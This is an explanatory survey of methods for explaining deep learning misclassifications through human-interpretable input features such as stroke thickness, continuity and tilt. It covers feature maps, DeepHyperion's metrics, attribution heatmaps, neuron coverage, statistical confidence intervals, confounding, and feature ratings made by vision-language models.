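# Explaining deep learning failures by human-interpretable features of test inputs

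## What an interpretable feature is and what it might explain

A deep learning model is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training and report its accuracy, the share of those examples it gets right. Accuracy measures how often the model makes mistakes, but not what kind it makes. A network that classifies images of handwritten digits can be right on about 99% of its test images, and its developer may still want to know what the misclassified images have in common. They might be faint or tilted, or the writer might have lifted the pen halfway through the stroke. Researchers who explain failures by features look for properties like these, which a person can check by looking at the images.

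### Features, failures and maps

An interpretable feature is a measurable property of a whole input that a person can name and recognise, such as the stroke thickness of a handwritten digit. The brightness of one pixel is not an interpretable feature, because it describes a single spot and nobody would characterise a digit by it. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) divides features into two groups. Structural features are properties of the input itself, such as stroke thickness or the number of turns in a road, and a tester can measure them before running the model. Behavioural features describe what the system does with the input, such as how much a car's steering varies along that road, so a tester has to run the system to measure them.

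A failure, which many papers call a "misbehaviour", is an output that differs from the expected one. It counts against the model only if the input is valid, meaning that it still belongs to the task and its intended label is still correct. If a test generator distorts an image of a five until people read it as a six, a network that outputs "six" has not failed.

Two systems recur throughout this literature. One is a convolutional network, a common design for image tasks, that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. This collection contains 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 pixels square. Zohdinasab and colleagues trained the example network from the Keras software library and measured 99.8% accuracy on the test images, which means it got about 20 of the 10,000 wrong. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*,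 trained the same design and found only 11 misclassified fives in the test set. Patterns are hard to find in so few errors, which is one reason researchers in this field often generate additional inputs.

The other system is a network with NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design that steers a simulated car in BeamNG. It takes the image from an onboard camera and outputs a steering angle. Zohdinasab and colleagues collected training data by having the simulator's autopilot, which has the full geometry of the road, drive on 30 random roads at up to 15 mph. Each test input is an entire two-lane road with grass on both sides and clear weather. The system fails if the car leaves its lane, since small errors in the angle are harmless if the car recovers. Each test takes minutes, compared with milliseconds for a digit, so the evidence about driving comes from far fewer inputs.

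A feature map is a grid whose axes are features. (In writing on convolutional networks the same phrase means the activations of a layer, which is something else.) Each square of the grid is a cell, which covers a small range of each feature and holds the inputs whose values fall in that range. To place an input, a tester rescales its feature value f to the range found in the data and multiplies by the number of cells G on that axis:

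cell number = G × (f − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), rounded down.

Suppose thickness, measured as the number of light pixels, runs from 40 to 190, and the axis has three cells numbered from 0. A five with 100 light pixels gets 3 × (100 − 40) / (190 − 40) = 1.2 and goes into cell 1, the middle one. The borders between cells depend on the lowest and highest values in the set, so one unusually bold digit can move both.

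Here is a small map of 1,200 fives, with made-up counts of how many the network misclassified in each cell:

| | Thin stroke | Medium stroke | Thick stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 1 of 100 | 1 of 700 | 2 of 150 |
| Small gap | 2 of 40 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 20 |
| Wide gap | 9 of 12 | 1 of 26 | 0 of 2 |

The network is right on 98.6% of these images, but more than half of its 17 failures are in one cell that holds 1% of the inputs. A cell's failure probability is the share of its inputs on which the model fails, here 9 of 12, or 0.75. The inputs in a cell form a slice, the general term for a subset of test inputs that share a describable property.

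### Attribution heatmaps

The best-known way to explain a model's output is an attribution heatmap, which shows which pixels or words contributed most to a single prediction. Two methods of making these heatmaps appear repeatedly in comparisons with features.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME divides an image into patches, makes many copies with some of the patches altered, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, which only has to imitate the original model on images close to this one. The heatmap colours each patch according to its weight in the linear model. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same image give slightly different heatmaps.

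*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's gradients to measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. The method computes these gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image. A pixel's attribution is the difference between its value in the image and in the baseline, multiplied by its average gradient along that line. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and on the baseline.

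A good heatmap can be quite specific. In one case from Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, Integrated Gradients marked the pixels that rounded off and closed the upper part of a misclassified five, making it resemble a nine. But each heatmap explains only one image, so a developer with 50 failures gets 50 heatmaps and has to work out alone what they have in common. Integrated Gradients also cannot highlight some properties, such as a gap in the stroke of an MNIST digit when the baseline is black. The gap consists of black background pixels, which don't differ from the baseline and so receive an attribution of exactly zero, although the heatmap may colour the ink on either side.

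Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella measured how much the two accounts differ. They took 250 misclassified images of the digit five and 250 misclassified film reviews, grouped each set once by feature-map cell and once by heatmap similarity, and scored the agreement between the groupings, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.65 for heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for those from LIME. In their example, a group of 100 inputs gets a score like this when the other method puts 23 of them in a different group. Only 11 of the fives came from the test set and two test generators produced the rest, so the digit result mostly concerns artificial images.

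### Neuron coverage

Software testers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes. In 2017 a testing tool called DeepXplore applied the idea to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six units. Four exceed a threshold of 0 and one exceeds 0.75, so the same test has a coverage of 0.67 at the first threshold and 0.17 at the second.

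Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the hope that a test set with higher coverage would reveal more defects. They started from adversarial attacks, which make small and often invisible changes to an image so that a model gives a wrong answer, and added a term that raises coverage by rewarding even activation across a layer. With eight networks and two attacks, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each and correlated coverage with the attack's success rate, which served as their measure of defects. Of 64 results, 2 showed a strong positive correlation, both for the same network and attack, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images (44 of 64 results) and, less often, with predictions that leaned towards a few classes (21 of 64).

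One weakness of the study is that the extra term competes with the attack for the same small change to the image. Average attack success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight, so some of the lost defects may come from a weaker attack rather than from coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

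Studies with other designs have mostly found the same. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural images instead of adversarial ones, with four datasets and five networks. They found that coverage did not correlate with faults, but one measure of image diversity did. (Their "features" are activations of a separate image network, which nobody can name, so they are not interpretable in the sense used here.) Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison on more data and larger models. Coverage-guided test generators again found fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, and retraining on images that raised coverage improved models no more than retraining on images that did not. However, the coverage-guided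 generators found different defects, which retraining on gradient-based attacks failed to repair.

Interest in coverage dipped in 2021 and then recovered as researchers proposed new criteria, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined one of these, a 2023 criterion that scores how much the units in a layer vary together. Shuffling the order of the test images changed the score by up to 10.42%. They also object more generally that coverage differs from the power to reveal faults, since a test set made up only of edge cases can expose many faults and cover little. They add that coverage studies have mostly counted only adversarial examples as faults. They want better criteria and trials against real or deliberately injected faults, but do not propose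 abandoning coverage.

Even a perfect coverage criterion would show only that certain units stayed inactive during testing. A developer could not tell from that whether to collect thinner digits or more tilted ones. Zohdinasab and colleagues make this complaint about coverage reports to argue for a map with readable axes.

### Locating, predicting and causing

Even when a map's axes are easy to interpret, it can be unclear what the map explains. For example, "thin, broken fives explain the failures" can mean that failures are concentrated among such fives, that new fives of this kind will fail, or that being thin and broken makes the network fail. These claims need different evidence, but researchers often move from one to another without saying so.

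Locating failures requires counting both successes and failures over enough inputs. In the made-up map above, 9 failures in 12 inputs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.47 to 0.91, according to Wilson's 95% interval, a standard formula for uncertain proportions. Zohdinasab and colleagues mark a cell as failure-prone only if its failure probability is above 0.8 and the lower end of its Wilson interval is above 0.65. At the 95% level, eight failures in eight inputs would meet these criteria, but five in five would not. The failure probability also depends on which inputs are counted. Theirs came from an automatic search that repeatedly altered the most failure-prone input it had found in some cell. The failure probability could be 0.9 among those inputs and much lower among the digits that people write.

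To test whether the marked cells predict failures, a tester has to fix the cells first, then collect new inputs from the source that matters and compare the failure rate in those cells with the rate elsewhere. The new inputs should not be near-copies of the old ones. Aghababaeyan and colleagues group similar misclassified inputs and count each group as one fault, assuming that its members fail for the same reason. A cell full of variations on one misclassified 5 may likewise reveal only one fault. Behavioural features are harder to use for prediction because their values are unknown until the system has run. *DeepHyperion*, for example, uses the car's average distance from the centre of its lane. The car fails when it strays too far from the centre, so the feature partly describes the failure itself. It may help an engineer understand what went wrong on a road, but it cannot predict failure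 on a road the car has not yet driven.

The causal claim is the hardest to support, because features occur together. A feature can appear to drive failures only because it occurs with another feature that does, which is called confounding. Among the made-up fives, 12 of 152 thin ones fail, compared with 3 of 876 medium ones. But only 1 in 100 thin fives with an unbroken stroke fails, and most of the difference between thin and medium fives comes from a dozen thin images that also have a wide gap. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella mention a well-known case in which a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and not by the animal. Adding a second axis to the map reveals a confounder only if someone thought to include that feature.

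Failure probabilities based on counts can't identify root causes, although Zohdinasab and colleagues describe theirs as "a form of root-cause analysis". For example, one of their maps plots fives by boldness and discontinuity, and they say that bold fives are hard to recognise when part of the figure closes into a circle, as in a six or a nine. If so, the closed loop, which neither axis measures, causes the failures, and boldness is only a common way of producing the loop.

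A controlled edit, which changes one feature of an input and leaves the others as they were, would support a causal claim. If thickening a misclassified thin five corrects the output, and thinning a correctly classified five makes the model misclassify it, thickness is probably a cause. LIME similarly disturbs patches of an image and reruns the model, but it edits regions of one image rather than a property that many images share. Controlled edits are hard to make even with digits, because thickening a stroke may also close a gap in the digit.

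## Measuring thickness, continuity and tilt

A claim about thin or broken digits is only as reliable as the way those properties are measured. People judge them by eye, but a feature map requires a number for every input. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab et al.) describes a way to turn these judgements into numbers. People first decide which properties to record, and the researchers then look for formulas whose values vary with people's judgements.

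### Choosing features by eye

The procedure starts with open coding, a method from qualitative research in which people label material in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. An assessor looks at one input at a time, types the name of a property and rates it on a scale. The scale usually has five levels, for example from −2 for a very thin stroke to +2 for a very thick one. A web application shows the existing labels so assessors can reuse a name instead of inventing a synonym.

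In a small pilot, two assessors rate each input independently. They then meet to discuss any ratings that differ by more than one level, agree on what each feature means and add features they had overlooked. After the meeting, a single assessor rates each remaining input.

Three of the four authors rated the digits. In the pilot, they used 30 random images from MNIST and identified boldness, smoothness (the absence of sharp angles) and discontinuity as features. They added rotation at the meeting and then rated another 200 images each, for a total of 630. All four authors rated the roads, 40 in the pilot and another 100 each afterwards, for a total of 440. They worked from drawings of each road seen from above, and identified smoothness, complexity (how many turns the road has) and orientation (how many compass directions it covers) as features.

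Next they wrote candidate formulas, or metrics, and computed them for all the rated inputs. For each feature they looked for the metric with the highest Pearson correlation with the ratings, and they accepted it only if the correlation was statistically significant. This coefficient is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The best metrics were these:

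| Input | Feature | Metric | Agreement in the pilot | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit | Discontinuity | Summed gaps between sections | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit | Rotation | Slope of a fitted line | Not measured | 0.43 |
| Digit | Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 (dropped) |
| Road | Smoothness | Minimum radius of curvature | 95.8% | 0.58 |
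| Road | Complexity | Turn count | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road | Orientation | Direction coverage | 89.5% | 0.66 |

Agreement here means the share of pilot inputs on which the two ratings differed by at most one level. Two people picking from five levels at random would meet this lenient standard 52% of the time, not much less than the 66% for smoothness. Rotation has no figure because the assessors introduced it after the pilot, and nobody compared two people's ratings of the same tilted digit. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, lists 100% for rotation, but a footnote explains that this refers to the assessors agreeing at the meeting on what rotation meant.

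The significance test is also easy to pass. With 630 images, a correlation of 0.08 would be enough. The test can rule out a metric that is almost unrelated to the feature, as it did with smoothness, but it can't show that a metric is accurate.

### The digit metrics

The metric for boldness counts light pixels, which are those with a value above 127 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). This measures the amount of ink, which depends on the stroke's length as well as its width. A stroke 60 pixels long and 2 wide has 120 light pixels, and so does a stroke 40 long and 3 wide, although the second is 50% thicker. A thin digit can even score higher than a thick one. For example, a thin 8 with a stroke 55 pixels long and 2 wide has 110 light pixels, while a heavy 1 with a stroke 20 long and 4 wide has 80.

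The rated images were a random sample of all ten digits, so differences in stroke length may partly explain why the correlation is no higher than 0.67. For the maps, Zohdinasab and colleagues started from fives only, which removes the differences between digits. But fives also vary in size, so a cell at the thin end of the axis may hold small fives of ordinary thickness. In that case, a developer who responded by collecting thinner fives would collect the wrong images.

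The discontinuity metric uses a program called Potrace to convert the image from pixels into curves, then adds up the straight-line distances between the end-points of consecutive sections. Its correlation of 0.90 is the highest in the table, but it gives one gap of six pixels the same value as two gaps of three pixels. The measured distance can also be larger than the visible gap, because Potrace traces the outline of the ink rather than the path of the pen, so the end-points lie somewhere on the outlines of the two pieces.

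The rotation metric is the slope of a straight line fitted to all pixels with a value above 0, so the faint grey pixels at the edge of a stroke count as much as the bright ones in the middle. The slope also depends on the shape of the digit. For example, the line fitted to an upright 7 can lean because the digit has a diagonal leg.

The best candidate metric for smoothness was the average angle of the curves that Potrace produced. At the consensus meeting, the assessors agreed that smoothness depends mostly on whether a digit has sharp angles. One sharp corner barely changes the average when a digit has many gentle curves, which may be why this metric failed. A better formula might also have failed, because the assessors disagreed so much. Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the feature, so their maps cannot show whether failures are more common among jagged digits than rounded ones.

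### The road metrics

To find a road's minimum radius of curvature, a program fits a circle through every three consecutive points along the road and takes the radius of the smallest circle. A low value means a sharp turn. Only the sharpest bend determines the value, so a gentle road with one hairpin gets the same score as a road full of hairpins.

The radius also varies widely among gentle roads, where the differences hardly matter to a car. In the extended version, Zohdinasab and colleagues replaced it with maximum curvature, which is 1 divided by the minimum radius. Suppose two gentle roads have minimum radii of 200 and 400 metres, and two sharp ones have 10 and 20 metres. By radius, the gentle pair is 200 apart and the sharp pair only 10. By curvature, the gentle pair is 0.0025 apart and the sharp pair 0.05, so a map with cells of equal size separates the sharp roads and groups the gentle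 ones. The correlation with the ratings barely changed, going from 0.58 to −0.60. (The sign flips because curvature rises as a road gets less smooth.)

Turn count is the number of times the road changes direction by more than 5° between one segment and the next. Read literally, this definition makes the count depend on how finely the road is divided. A 90° bend in 3° steps has no turns, but the same bend in 10° steps has several. Direction coverage divides the compass into 36 sectors of 10° and counts how many of them the road's segments point into. A road can't cover many directions without turning, so this metric overlaps with the other two. The procedure doesn't check whether the chosen metrics are independent.

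The two behavioural features are the standard deviation of the steering angle and the car's average distance from the centre of its lane. They came from an earlier study of driving quality and did not go through the rating procedure. The extended version labels them "passenger comfort" and "safety", but its correlation table has no entry for either, so these labels were not checked against human judgement the way the structural features were.

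### What the correlations leave out

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line relation with the metric accounts for. It is 81% for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and only 18% for rotation. If the ratings and the metric both followed a bell curve, ranking two random digits by the rotation metric would match an assessor's judgement of which leans further to the right in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The equivalent figures are 73% for boldness and 86% for discontinuity.

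Some of the shortfall may come from the assessors, who rated in whole levels and may have used the scale differently from one another. But if the rotation metric were perfect, only 18% of the variation in the ratings would reflect real tilt, which seems implausible for a property people can see at a glance.

On a feature map, measurement errors put digits in the wrong cells. Random errors mostly blur the map by mixing misclassified digits with correctly classified ones. Errors that depend on the digit's shape are worse because they can create a false pattern. Suppose a network misclassifies fives with a long top bar, and the bar also skews the line fitted to measure tilt. The failures would then gather at the tilted end of the axis even though the digits are upright. A developer would see a tilt problem and might add tilted digits to the training data, which would not help.

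Zohdinasab and colleagues used the same images to choose each metric and to report its correlation, which tends to inflate the correlation of the chosen metric. With 630 images this matters little, as the sampling error of a correlation near 0.43 is only about 0.03. A bigger limitation is that the authors were also the assessors. They had discussed at length what each feature meant, and they knew they would later need a formula for it. The correlations therefore show that the metrics follow the judgement of a few people who had agreed what to look for. Someone who sees the word "boldness" on a map for the first time may understand it differently.

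The assessors could also see the system's output, such as the predicted digit, which could tempt them to look for features that explain failures. But at 99.8% accuracy, only one or two of the 630 digits would have been failures. For digits, the procedure therefore shows how ordinary inputs differ from each other, which may not be what makes the rare ones fail. If a property occurs in 2% of digits, a random pilot of 30 images has a 55% chance of containing no example of it, so the assessors could easily fail to name the closed loop that makes some bold fives look like a six or a nine.

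Only named properties can become axes, so the method relies on experts' ability to define meaningful features. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and add that defining such features can be difficult for systems with complex inputs. In her doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) gives this dependence on experts as a reason for extracting features automatically.

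### Thickness and slant in Morpho-MNIST

Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, derived their measures from the geometry of the stroke. They wanted to test whether models that generate images had learned properties such as thickness, and for this they needed to measure new images automatically. The original images are too coarse, since a width measured in whole pixels would jump in large steps. Castro and colleagues process each image as follows:

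1. They enlarge it four times, to 112 pixels square.
2. They make every pixel either ink or background, with the border at half the image's own brightness range so that faint digits don't disappear.
3. For every ink pixel, they compute the distance to the nearest edge of the stroke.
4. They find the skeleton, the line of pixels that are equally far from two or more points on the edge. It runs along the middle of the stroke.

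Stroke thickness is twice the average distance from the skeleton to the edge. Stroke length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels, so a diagonal step counts as 1.41, not 1. Of the two strokes with 120 light pixels each, one now has a thickness of about 2 and a length of about 60, and the other has a thickness of about 3 and a length of about 40. Thickness is still an average, so a stroke that is 2 pixels wide in one half and 4 in the other gets a thickness of 3.

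The slant α comes from the positions of the ink:

α = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂)

To get S₁₂, the program multiplies each pixel's brightness by its horizontal and vertical distances from the digit's centre, then adds up the results. For S₂₂, it multiplies the brightness by the square of the vertical distance instead. Image rows are numbered from top to bottom, so the minus sign makes a rightward slant positive. For a straight stroke that moves one pixel to the right for every four pixels up, S₁₂/S₂₂ is −0.25 and the slant is 14°.

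This formula also amounts to fitting a line to the ink, but it gives bright pixels more weight than faint ones. It still can't separate a 7's lean from its shape. It describes a shear, not a rotation. A shear slides each row sideways, as in italic type, and leaves the top bar of a 5 level, while a rotation tips the bar too. A sheared digit and a rotated one can therefore have the same slant value but look different to a person.

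A slanted digit needs a wider upright box than the same digit standing straight. At a slant of 14°, a digit 20 pixels tall would gain 5 pixels of apparent width. To keep slant from affecting their width measure, Castro and colleagues use a parallelogram whose sides slant with the digit. They also ignore the outermost 1% of the ink on each side so that stray pixels don't determine the width.

Castro and colleagues do not measure continuity, but in describing how they add artificial breaks to digits, they warn that people can easily mistake a single break for a true gap between strokes. The same ambiguity affects the discontinuity metric, because a writer may lift the pen before adding the top bar of a five.

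Researchers still use the Morpho-MNIST code. *LeapFactual* (2025), which presents a method for explaining classifiers with altered images, reports errors in thickness, slant and the other measures as a share of the true value. This works poorly for slant because the true slant can be close to zero. For a digit that leans by half a degree, an error of one degree would count as a 200% error.

### Ratings from vision-language models

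A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A tester could ask one to rate a digit's boldness from −2 to +2 instead of writing a formula. This approach would be most useful for properties such as smoothness. Recent tests of such ratings mostly used photographs, rocks or road scenes, so their results may not apply to handwriting.

Ratings from vision language models can be highly repeatable. In *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models* (2026), Llama 4 rated photographs five times for each named property, such as greenness or the presence of plants. A second model, Qwen3-VL, had a reliability across runs of 0.99 for differences between photographs by the same person and of 0.83 to 0.94 for differences between people. But repeatability doesn't show that a rating measures the intended property, since a count of light pixels is also perfectly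 repeatable and doesn't measure thickness.

Agreement with people depends on the property and the model. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compares models with human scales of contrast and colourfulness. The rank correlation for contrast was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.14 for Intern, while for colourfulness it reached 0.93. These coefficients and their p-values are consistent with a comparison of only seven items, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), models judged how similar pairs of rocks were, and the researchers inferred from the answers which properties they reflected. The models matched people well on lightness, grain size and shininess. For red-green hue, the correlation was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

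A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still be consistently too high or too low. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) found correlations above 0.75 with people's ratings of the emotions that images evoke, but the models overestimated how strong the emotions were. If a tester defines cells by human ratings and then has a model place new inputs, a shift like this puts inputs in the wrong cells.

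Labels for road scenes show a similar shift. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping systems in recent cars, used GPT-4o to sort video frames into preset categories. Its labels matched those of people on over 94% of 2,000 images, and on over 85% in each category. When it was wrong, it often rated a scene as more severe than people did. This tendency, which the developers welcome as caution, would distort a failure probability. If a car fails in 30 of 100 truly severe scenes, and GPT-4o also labels as severe 50 ordinary scenes with one failure among them, the apparent failure probability of severe scenes drops from 0.30 to 0.21.

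In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), models recognised 73% of the named driving conditions present in camera images. The researchers consider this too low for a safety check inside a moving car but useful for sorting recorded images, where people can correct mistakes. Sorting test inputs by feature is closer to sorting recorded images.

Results are weaker for geometric properties such as thickness and tilt. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested whether models could spot items with an odd colour, orientation or size, and GPT-4o reached only 46% accuracy. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), three models matched or beat people at recognising objects but did poorly at comparing positions, orientations and sizes. Both studies are from the first half of 2025 or shortly after, and newer models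 may do better, as Nowicki and colleagues found for emotions.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) suggests that models' errors arise partly when they turn what they have encoded into an answer. The models estimated how far a textured surface slants away from the viewer. Their answers stuck to certain values instead of changing gradually with the slant, although features inside their vision components correlated strongly with the geometry.

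*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that models share a human error in judging where a line would lead if it continued. The models encoded the line's direction accurately but chose the same wrong target as people do, and changing the prompt did not help. Sharing this bias would improve a model's score under the procedure in *DeepHyperion*, which selects metrics by their correlation with human ratings, but would count as an error under the geometric definitions in *Morpho-MNIST*.

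## Error rates in existing test sets, sorted by feature

Once a tester has a metric for each feature, the simplest way to look for patterns in a model's failures is to use an existing test set. The tester measures a feature on every input, sorts the inputs into bins by value and compares the bins' failure rates. This takes little work because the test set comes with the correct answers. With MNIST, the failure rates are also for digits that people wrote rather than ones from a generator.

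The tester has to decide where the bins begin and end. Bins of equal width, as on a feature map, can leave the ends of the axis almost empty. The tester can instead set the borders so that every bin holds the same number of inputs. The MNIST test set contains 892 fives, so the thinnest third would form a bin of about 297. That is enough for a fairly precise estimate, but such a large bin can hide a small group of inputs that often fail. If 5 of the 10 thinnest fives failed and only 3 of the other 287 did, the failure probability for the whole bin would be 2.7%.

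### How many inputs a bin needs

The Wilson interval shows how far a bin's true failure rate might be from the observed one. For x failures among n inputs, let p = x/n. The interval extends by a margin on either side of a centre:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If a bin has 9 failures in 10 inputs, the centre is (0.9 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.79 and the margin is 0.19, so the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. A second bin with 18 failures in 20 inputs has the same observed rate but a narrower interval, from 0.70 to 0.97. *DeepHyperion* requires a lower limit of 0.65 for failure-prone cells, so only the second bin would qualify.

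A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly in small bins. For 9 failures in 10, it gives an impossible upper limit of 1.09. For 0 failures in 20, it gives an interval of zero width, although 20 inputs can't prove that the model never fails there. Wilson's upper limit for that bin is 0.16. Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but a bin with many digits by the same writer gives less information than the same number of independent inputs.

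Accurate models misclassify too few test inputs to fill the cells of a feature map. Zohdinasab and colleagues found 11 misclassified fives in their test set. On a five-by-five map of two features, the average cell would hold 36 fives and less than half a failure. If a cell at the edge held 5 images and 2 of them were misclassified, the confidence interval for its error rate would run from 0.12 to 0.77.

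Comparing the error rates of two groups of digits is just as difficult. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of thick digits and 0.4% of thin ones. A tester would need about 11,700 digits in each group, more than the whole MNIST test set, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Less accurate models provide more evidence because they misclassify more test inputs. The film-review classifier that Zohdinasab and colleagues also studied had a test accuracy of 88.0% and misclassified 1,924 positive reviews. A map with 25 cells would have an average of 77 of these failures per cell. With the counts of correctly classified reviews, that is enough to compare error rates by the number of positive words, negative words or verbs.

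### Features that occur together

Even with plenty of data, a difference between bins may be the result of confounding. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Tilted digits | Upright digits | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 40 of 400 fail (10%) | 8 of 400 fail (2%) | 48 of 800 fail (6%) |
| Thick | 10 of 100 fail (10%) | 14 of 700 fail (2%) | 24 of 800 fail (3%) |

When digits are sorted only by thickness, as in the last column, thin digits fail twice as often as thick ones, a statistically significant difference, but only because more of them are tilted. Half of the thin digits are tilted, compared with an eighth of the thick ones. The failure rate is 10% for tilted digits and 2% for upright ones, whether the stroke is thin or thick.

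Splitting the table by tilt helps, whereas collecting more digits of the same kind would only narrow the intervals around 6% and 3%. The tester can also calculate what each failure rate would be if thin and thick digits had the same share of tilted ones. Using the share across all 1,600 digits, 31%, gives a failure rate of 4.5% for both.

Tilt could be a proxy for an unmeasured feature, for example if a few writers both lean their digits and leave out the top bar of the five. Each additional feature also divides the data further. Five features with five bins each make 3,125 cells, most of which would be empty in a test set of 10,000 digits. A controlled edit of the tilt is much more likely to show whether tilt itself causes the errors.

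### Trying many slices

Testers usually check several features, and the more they check, the more likely they are to find a striking error rate by chance. If a feature has no connection to failures, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive 5% of the time. With 20 such features, all independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The same thing happens when a tester picks out the worst cell on a map. If a map has 25 cells with 40 inputs each, and the model's true failure rate is 5% in every cell, there is a 71% chance that at least one cell will have five or more failures, an observed rate of 12.5% or higher. A developer who collected more training data for that cell would be responding to noise. The cell's observed failure rate would probably fall back towards 5% on new test inputs, and the developer might conclude that the fix had worked.

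One safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 25 cells, the p-value of a difference must be below 0.2% instead of 5%. The correction covers only the comparisons that the tester reports, so it fails if the tester also tried several bin borders and kept the ones with the clearest pattern. It also makes real differences harder to detect, which is a serious problem when failures are few. The other safeguard is to check the suspicious slice on new data.

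### Photographs with and without a buckle

Photographs are harder to sort than digits because no simple formula measures properties such as an unusual pose. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) took the features from a second network instead of paying people to annotate images. They studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network then several years old, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

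The second network had the same design, but its developers had trained it to withstand small adversarial changes to the image. Such training tends to produce units that respond to things people recognise. Singla and colleagues ran every photograph through this network and recorded how strongly each unit in its last hidden layer responded. For each class, they chose the 20 units whose responses gave the most information about whether the original model failed. They then trained a small decision tree, which splits the photographs by whether a unit's response exceeds a threshold, so that failures collect on one side. To find out what a unit responds to, people looked at the six images that most strongly activated it, heatmaps, and copies of the images altered to exaggerate the feature.

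Some of the failure patterns they found were these:

| Class | Feature that was weak or absent | Error rate in the whole class | Error rate without the feature | Share of the class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | Buckle | 31% | 42% | 64% |
| Monastery | Greenery | 39% | 63% | 35% |
| Hog | Pinkish animal | 33% | 68% | 78% |
| Baseball | Stitching | 11% | 30% | 97% |

The comparison with the whole class understates the difference, because the class includes the purses without a buckle. Calculated from the published shares, the error rate among purses with a clear buckle is about 21%, half the rate among the others. Each group contains more than 600 photographs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search through the network's roughly 2,000 units.

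These numbers come from the model's training images. Singla and colleagues used them because ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 validation images, which are set aside for testing. With 50 purses, the error rate for a group of 24 with 10 errors would have an interval from 0.24 to 0.61, too wide to conclude much about buckles. But a model is trained on the correct answers for its training images, so its errors on them may differ from its errors on new ones. Zohdinasab and colleagues avoided training data for this reason.

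The names of the features are also uncertain. In a study with 312 online workers, most of the 1,200 visualisations scored above the midpoint of the scale for ease of description. However, different people briefly described one that counted as easy to describe as "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". In a second study, all 14 machine-learning practitioners could describe the features in at least one of the two classes they inspected, and 10 could do so in both.

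Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and write that its purpose is to guide engineers, not to predict failure. A person still has to judge whether the model depends too much on a real part of the object, such as the buckle, or on something incidental, such as the greenery around a monastery.

### Human annotations in ImageNet-X

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images for *ImageNet-X*. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class. They marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, lighting and texture, and described the main difference in words. The typical images were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence, so what counted as typical depended partly on that model.

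Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the images and background for about 70%, so these factors barely distinguished one image from another. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore used a language model to choose the one factor closest to each written description. This left 15,031 images for pose and 14,743 for background, but only 80 in which another object blocked the view and 41 with multiple objects. Annotators had ticked multiple objects for 1,837 images, so the results for this factor depend heavily on how the language model matched the descriptions.

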